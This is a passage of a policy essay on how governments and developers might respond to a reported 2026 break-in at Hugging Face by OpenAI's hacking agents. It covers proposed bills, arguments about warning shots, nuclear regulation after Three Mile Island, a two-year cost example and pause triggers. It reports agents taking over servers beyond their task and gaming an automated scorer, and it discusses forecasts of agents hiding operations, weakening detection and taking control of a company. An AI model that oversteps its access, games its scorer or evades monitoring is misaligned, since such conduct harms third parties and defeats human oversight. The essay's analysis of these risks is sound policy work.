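| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, including for models used internally |
| Support | No Republican sponsor | No Republican sponsor | One Republican sponsor |
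| Form | Proposed bill | Proposed bill | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, because it covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in, so a rule that applied only before release could have missed it. The act would also let CAISI limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities, and would make developers liable for unintended actions against third parties. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to stop dangerous activity almost immediately.

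The clearest change in Congress between July and December was in how proposals treat state law. The original FRONTIER Act set uniform national standards partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three later proposals would override stronger state laws. The revision may have reduced support for the FRONTIER Act, since Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined the new version.

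None of these proposals is likely to pass soon. Bills that have not become law lapse when a new Congress convenes in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Even if the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its first month, most of the measures would not begin until July 2028, two years after the break-in.

The proposed ban on superintelligence goes further than any of the three. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, and it would also pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Sanders was still calling for both in December (Newsweek, 2026, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*). The break-in may have helped the campaign but did not start it, since scientists, celebrities and religious leaders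 had already made a similar demand in October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*).

It is too early to call the response a failure, since the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months and only four and a half had passed by early December. Attention had not clearly faded by then either. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, and Sanders said AI had been a major issue in the midterm elections. However, people did not have to give anything up to tell a pollster they wanted guardrails, and Downs would expect a harder test when voters and companies have to accept slower development or higher prices.

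### The view that warnings will fail

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) doubt that a clear warning will come in time. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a halt to frontier AI development. In their view, early signs of danger appear in their least worrying form, such as a model that tries to escape only occasionally and only in a contrived test. Slightly worse behaviour then seems like nothing new. They also argue that an AI system capable of taking over would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker system and may lead them to the wrong conclusion. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers could argue that they need better AI to defend against pandemics.

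Their main historical example is Covid-19. Whether or not a laboratory caused the pandemic, it drew far more attention to the dangers of research on hazardous viruses, but governments did not ban the riskiest experiments. As an example of the opposite problem, they describe how US officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to justify doing so, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. An event can therefore produce a drastic response, but the people who were ready beforehand largely decide what that response is.

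Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that people recognise a warning only if they already know what kind of event would show that AI is dangerous, can identify it quickly, and can see what to do next. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the cause, most of the public has stopped paying attention. Elmore recommends explaining the risks before an incident occurs.

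The events of 2026 support some of this pessimism. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", but the security specialist Cris Thomas replied that people had designed the experiment, weakened the safeguards and kept the test running. Thomas had a good case, since better network security would very probably have prevented the break-in. People can accept his explanation and still take the event seriously, but those who accept only his explanation will want better network security and may see no need for rules on how companies train models.

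The reaction in 2026 was much stronger than the collective shrug that Yudkowsky and Soares said had met earlier signs. Hardly anyone outside the affected companies felt any effect of the break-in, yet it led to state investigations and helped put AI safety on the agenda in Washington. It was unusually easy to tell who was responsible, because OpenAI admitted that its agents were. The next incident may come from an anonymous user of an open-weight model, and politicians would have no obvious company to question.

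### Prepared proposals and the last clear warning

On a more hopeful view, a first incident can lead governments to act if someone has a proposal ready. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when a problem that people can't ignore coincides with a workable solution and favourable politics. Advocates can draft a bill, estimate its cost and find sponsors before an incident happens.

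In 2026 the first two conditions largely held, but the politics favoured voluntary measures. The FRONTIER Act was ready within two days but did not pass. The White House accord advanced further because it needed no vote and required little that companies strongly opposed. Preparation therefore helps but is not enough, and it can help a weak proposal as much as a strong one.

Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator of the break-in, fears that it may be the last warning this clear. The agents left extensive records because they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. Agents that wanted to fool people could hide their activity much better, and companies might also conceal such activity. Cotra expects that within about six months, frontier agents will be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. If they did, they might bring newer models into the operation and weaken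 the systems meant to detect it, until they controlled the company's work.

Cotra also judged that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the break-in felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is hard to evaluate because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. Agents that could hide also might not choose to, or might not be able to keep it up for years. The argument about evidence is stronger. If developers report no major control incidents in 2027, the public may not know whether the agents have become safer or harder to catch. Even if Cotra's forecast is wrong, governments should not count on another incident being as well documented as this one.

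### What would make a response last

A lasting response has to keep working after voters lose interest. The Oil Pollution Act, passed after the Exxon Valdez spill, set a timetable for phasing out single-hulled tankers that ran until 2015, long after most people had stopped thinking about the spill. It also provided for a clean-up fund financed by a tax on oil, so the money did not depend on continued public alarm.

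An AI law could use the same methods. It could give a regulator permanent staff, income from fees on frontier developers, and the power to demand records and stop dangerous activities. It could also require an independent investigation whenever an agent causes a serious enough incident, so that politicians would not have to decide case by case. The White House accord and task force have none of these protections, so a later administration could abandon them as easily as the Trump administration ended the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025.

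The law would also have to change as the technology does. The Montreal Protocol began with limited cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals and let governments tighten them as evidence and substitutes improved. Congress could similarly start with emergency powers and incident investigations, which need little preparation, and add detailed testing standards later. Congress would not have to wait 18 months for the most useful parts or depend on another frightening incident to finish the rest.

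## Should institutions intervene early or wait for more evidence?

A law that gives a regulator emergency powers now and detailed standards later would still restrict some activities before the evidence of serious harm is conclusive. Even people who agree about what has already happened disagree about whether to intervene this early. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a government could have limited all highly capable agents immediately, or waited to learn whether OpenAI's training, its test or its network was the main cause.

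### The case for acting early

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the basic problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). For example, a hospital can easily reject a scheduling agent before buying it. Five years later, once the staff who did the scheduling have left, removing the agent could disrupt every ward.

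Half of Collingridge's dilemma is about the danger of acting in ignorance, although people often cite it as a reason to act early. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still work when people make mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. A hospital, for example, might try an AI agent on one ward and keep the old system running on the others.

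In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) tested the dilemma against 40 years of experience and found that regulators often caught up. For example, governments made manufacturers clean up their cars, although millions of dirty ones were already on the road. It helped that exhaust fumes are measurable and that the damage was mostly gradual. Regulators did worse with newly discovered kinds of harm, with risks that depend on how people use a product, and with technologies that are hard to define. Parson put AI in the last group, so the success with cars is only modestly reassuring.

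The best argument for acting early is that some harm cannot be undone. A government can repeal an unnecessary rule, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Delaying AI can also do permanent harm, since a patient may die waiting for a treatment that AI could have helped to find. The argument for early action is therefore strongest when waiting would permanently remove an option, as it would if a developer were about to release a model's weights, and weaker when the developer can quickly switch the service off.

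Rapid growth in a technology's productivity may also justify more caution. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled how quickly society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the risks. They found that adoption should be gradual, and that faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt more slowly if the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to productivity. This theoretical result depends on the link between productivity and damage, which is plausible for hacking agents, since they can do more harm as they become more capable, but less so for a program that reads X-rays.

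Waiting for more evidence is also pointless if nobody can learn from it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire's probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line. AI developers cannot similarly trace a model's behaviour to its parts. Yudkowsky and Soares also fear that people will use the prospect of a clearer alarm as an excuse to delay.

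In the 2026 investigations, OpenAI and Anthropic both identified flawed training tasks as a possible cause of the incidents, but neither company could establish how much those tasks had contributed to a particular incident. Another year of research would probably narrow down the causes but not settle them.

### The case for waiting

People who want more evidence may still doubt that AI is safe. They mainly worry that a hasty measure may address the wrong cause, as when the maker of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine modified a switch and told hospitals that the machine was safer. A law can make such a mistake harder to correct, because companies will have spent money complying with it and officials will have jobs enforcing it.

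Restrictions can also discourage useful work. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2022 that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. Some of the lost inventions may have been unsafe, but others would probably have helped patients.

Large companies can usually bear the cost of new rules more easily than small ones. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a developer with $10 million spends half. A rule that applies only to companies above a certain size avoids this problem, but it misses small operators who run dangerous agents.

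Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that having fewer AI developers would also reduce safety. If thousands of products rely on one model, a single flaw affects all of them, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside researchers would have the access to find such flaws.

Emergency powers can also be too broad or last too long. In a later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say stronger justification is needed for measures that respond to harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict people who did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. Normal lawmaking was slower but produced a better law, which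 applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience. Measures such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government are useful whether or not AI turns out to be catastrophically dangerous. They also protect against incidents with causes that nobody has predicted. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy for competitive reasons too.

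This is a strong case for investing in resilience but a weaker one for relying on it, because a new hacking ability may spread faster than hospitals can adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

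"AI as Normal Technology" overstates how likely organisations are to stop an agent that behaves badly. It gives the example of a robot that steals paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly, and predicts that people would shut the robot down and redesign it immediately. In July 2026, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its servers, and normal business caution did not prevent a repeat.

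Waiting produces evidence only if someone looks for it. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. This is much better than waiting passively, provided the experiments stay small. But experiments can spread, as OpenAI's hacking test did when it reached another company's servers.

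### Did regulators overreact to Three Mile Island?

Critics of early intervention often cite the regulation of nuclear power after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The accident caused no immediate deaths or injuries, and the roughly two million people living nearby received an average radiation dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. Yet the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) temporarily stopped licensing reactors and introduced hundreds of new requirements, some of them for plants already running or half-built.

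The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation for much of what followed the accident. Reactors that were under construction at the time and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build. The cost figures exclude interest, so the full cost of the delays was higher. The institute supports nuclear power, but its argument relies on a widely cited study of construction costs.

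The main objection is that the industry was in trouble before the accident. According to the Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?*, construction costs had already risen by 190% among 48 reactors that utilities began after 1967 and finished before the accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011) make the fullest case in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause…?*:

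- About 40% of all cancelled reactors were cancelled before 1979, and utilities placed their last order in 1978.
- Growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7% a year to 3%, which left many utilities with more power stations than they needed.
- Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, a severe problem for projects that borrow heavily and take years to build.

These facts make it unlikely that the new rules alone ended reactor construction in the US, but they do not show that the rules had little effect. The other 60% of cancellations came in 1979 or later, and stricter rules may have been the deciding factor in some of them. Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident raised costs and delayed plants under construction.

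Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) put the turning point later. Their preliminary study, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that the number of reactors kept growing after Three Mile Island and stalled only after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. But utilities were still finishing reactors they had started in the 1970s, so this growth does not show that they were willing to order new ones.

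After Chernobyl, the fossil fuel industry gave more money to US politicians, and its donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. Companies can use an accident to hold back a competitor, and the resulting rules may protect those companies more than the public.

The costs came with safety benefits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* (2009) reports that significant safety events fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. The regulator was assessing its own work, and its figures start six years after the accident, so they do not show what would have happened without the new rules. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) offers some independent support, finding that the risk of unplanned shutdowns, which put heavy stress on a reactor's equipment, fell substantially after the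 safety programme began.

A full assessment also has to include what replaced nuclear power. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014) examines two nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley that closed for years from 1985, under closer scrutiny from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Coal plants replaced their output almost exactly, air pollution rose, and babies in the most polluted counties weighed about 134 grams less at birth. However, inspectors had recorded 652 violations in four years at one of the nuclear plants, and an independent review of the other found that operators could not safely shut the reactors down in an accident. The closures were therefore reasonable, but ignoring the pollution from the replacement coal power was a mistake.

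The same omission affects comparisons that favour nuclear power. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Costs* reports that higher electricity prices after the Fukushima accident caused 1,280 extra deaths in Japan's largest cities, compared with an estimated 130 from radiation. But the 130 deaths resulted from the accident that had already happened. Judging the decision to close other reactors requires comparing the 1,280 deaths with those that further accidents would have caused if the reactors had kept running.

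Rules introduced after Three Mile Island imposed large costs on half-built nuclear plants, but the accident alone did not destroy the industry. The most important part of the comparison for AI may be coal, the more harmful substitute for nuclear power. If a government restricts a closed model and its users move to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards, the restriction could similarly increase the total risk.

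### A two-year example

A simple calculation shows when it is worth waiting for information. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an incident that causes a $100 million loss. A safety measure costs $3 million a year and is equally likely to be strong, cutting the chance to 5%, or weak, cutting it to 9%. A year of investigation would show which it is.

A strong measure prevents an average loss of 5 each year, for a net gain of 2 after its cost of 3. A weak one prevents an average loss of only 1, for a net loss of 2. A government that acts now and keeps the measure for both years breaks even on average. If the government waits, it gains nothing in the first year and adopts the measure in the second only if the measure is strong. This gives it a 50% chance of gaining 2, or an average gain of 1, so waiting is better.

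If the loss is 1,000, even the weak measure is worth having. The strong measure gains 47 a year and the weak one 7, for an average of 27. Acting now gains 54 over two years, while waiting gains 27. The investigation has no value in this case because no result would change the decision.

| Policy | Average gain if the loss is 100 | Average gain if the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now and keep the measure for both years | 0 | 54 |
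| Wait a year, then adopt the measure only if it is worth its cost | 1 | 27 |
| Act now, investigate, and drop the measure if it is not worth its cost | 1 | 54 |

Waiting is better if the loss is below about 129, and acting now is better above that. The third policy, which is to act now but drop the measure if investigation shows it does not work, is never worse than keeping the measure regardless, and it is better than waiting if the loss is above 100. Its advantage depends on being able to investigate while the measure is in force, and on the government actually dropping a measure that fails.

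The example leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **Lost options:** If the capability spreads during the year of waiting and halves what the measure can achieve, the gain from waiting falls from 1 to 0 for the smaller loss, and from 27 to 12 for the larger one.
- **Growth:** If the chance of an incident doubles in the second year, acting now gains 3 for the smaller loss and waiting gains 3.5. Future growth is therefore not enough to justify acting today, unless it also makes later action harder or the investigation takes too long.
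- **Failed investigations:** If the investigation has only a 50% chance of reaching an answer, the gain from waiting falls from 1 to 0.5 for the smaller loss.
- **Ruinous losses:** The calculation treats one loss of 1,000 as equal to ten losses of 100, but a society may recover from the ten and not from the one.

This calculation also leaves out how the costs and losses are distributed. The developer may bear most of the cost of the measure while strangers bear most of the loss from an incident, so a developer that counted only its own costs and losses would wait too often.

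Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the 10% figure. They argue that there is no good set of past cases or precise model for calculating the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that people's estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious objection to any single answer the calculation gives. But a government that waits is also judging the risk, if only implicitly. Here it needs to know only whether the loss is well above or well below 129, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

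### Triggers set in advance

An institution can also decide now what it will do if a specified event happens later. For example, a developer could promise to stop all hacking tests if an agent takes control of a system outside its task, and to restart them only after an outside review. The promise imposes little burden if the event never happens, and staff do not have to argue about the response during an emergency.

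The answer depends largely on what triggers intervention. If the trigger is deaths or huge financial losses, intervention may come too late. A trigger based on what a model can do would allow earlier intervention, but models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. Control incidents and near misses are a useful compromise. A trigger based on entry into another company's systems would have stopped OpenAI's tests on 20 July 2026, when OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face. One based on the takeover of OpenAI's own server would have stopped them on 5 July, before the break-in began.

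Developers know the most about their models, but they have a financial reason to set the threshold for intervention too high or to reinterpret it when a release is due. Legislators do not have this conflict, but they cannot rewrite a technical threshold every few months. Parson recommends giving expert bodies more power to define and adjust such rules, but acknowledges that this would make regulation less democratic.

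A reasonable compromise is for legislators to decide which harms to prevent and what happens when a model crosses a threshold. An expert regulator could set that threshold in measurable terms, and an assessor whom the developer cannot dismiss could judge whether a model has crossed it. A missed or obstructed test should count as crossing the threshold, since otherwise a developer could avoid the consequences by not testing.

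A company that stops alone may lose customers to competitors that carry on. Stopping can still be worthwhile, depending more on how much activity moves to those competitors than on how many of them refuse to follow. In the two-year example, suppose companies responsible for half the risk adopt a strong measure. With a loss of 100, they prevent an average loss of 2.5 a year at a cost of 1.5, so the measure is worthwhile. But if half of their customers move to companies without it, the benefit falls to 1.25, which is less than the cost if the cost stays at 1.5.

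The Montreal Protocol took effect only after countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals had joined, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. AI companies could similarly agree to a pause that starts once developers with most of the world's frontier computing power have joined. They would need a way to check that the others had stopped, and a government's permission if competition law prohibited the agreement. A company facing a danger like the one on 5 July should stop its own tests without waiting for others to agree.

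### Temporary pauses and expiry dates

A pause is most useful when people agree beforehand on what they will do with the time. In the 1970s, biologists suspended some early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. They assessed the risk and resumed the work under stricter laboratory rules, and the disaster they feared did not happen. Parson points out that this outcome could have been due to good judgement or good luck.

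The biologists' pause was fairly easy to organise because the field was small and public agencies paid for much of the research. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a pause among them is possible, but they depend on private investors who expect new products. A pause could not stop people from running downloaded models. It should also allow research, because researchers have to run an agent to learn how it fails. Developers could stop using a model on live systems and continue to study it inside a sealed network.

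Restrictions can outlast a pause. The NRC resumed licensing after Three Mile Island, but Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the start of a permanent increase in safety regulation. If a rule expires after two years unless lawmakers renew it, its supporters have to show that it is still worth keeping. This resembles the third policy in the table, in which the government acts now and drops a measure that turns out to be weak.

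A year without an incident barely helps lawmakers decide whether to renew a rule. In the two-year example, the chance of such a year is 95% with the strong measure and 91% with the weak one, so the probability that the measure is strong rises only from 50% to 51%. Lawmakers will therefore need other evidence, such as near misses, direct tests of the safeguards, and data on how many users have moved to less safe models. They should fund the collection of this evidence from the rule's first day and require the regulator to publish it before the renewal vote.

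Expiry dates also have drawbacks. Companies may put off expensive changes if they expect a rule to lapse, and legislators may renew it out of habit. Rules that cost little and help whatever the cause of an incident, such as requirements to record agents' actions, do not need an expiry date. Restrictions on training, use or release generally do, but what happens when lawmakers do not act should depend on whether the effects of a lapse can be reversed. Lawmakers can restore a limit on how companies use agents a week after it expires by accident. But if a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models expires, a developer can publish them the same day and they cannot be recalled, so that ban should continue until lawmakers vote to end it.
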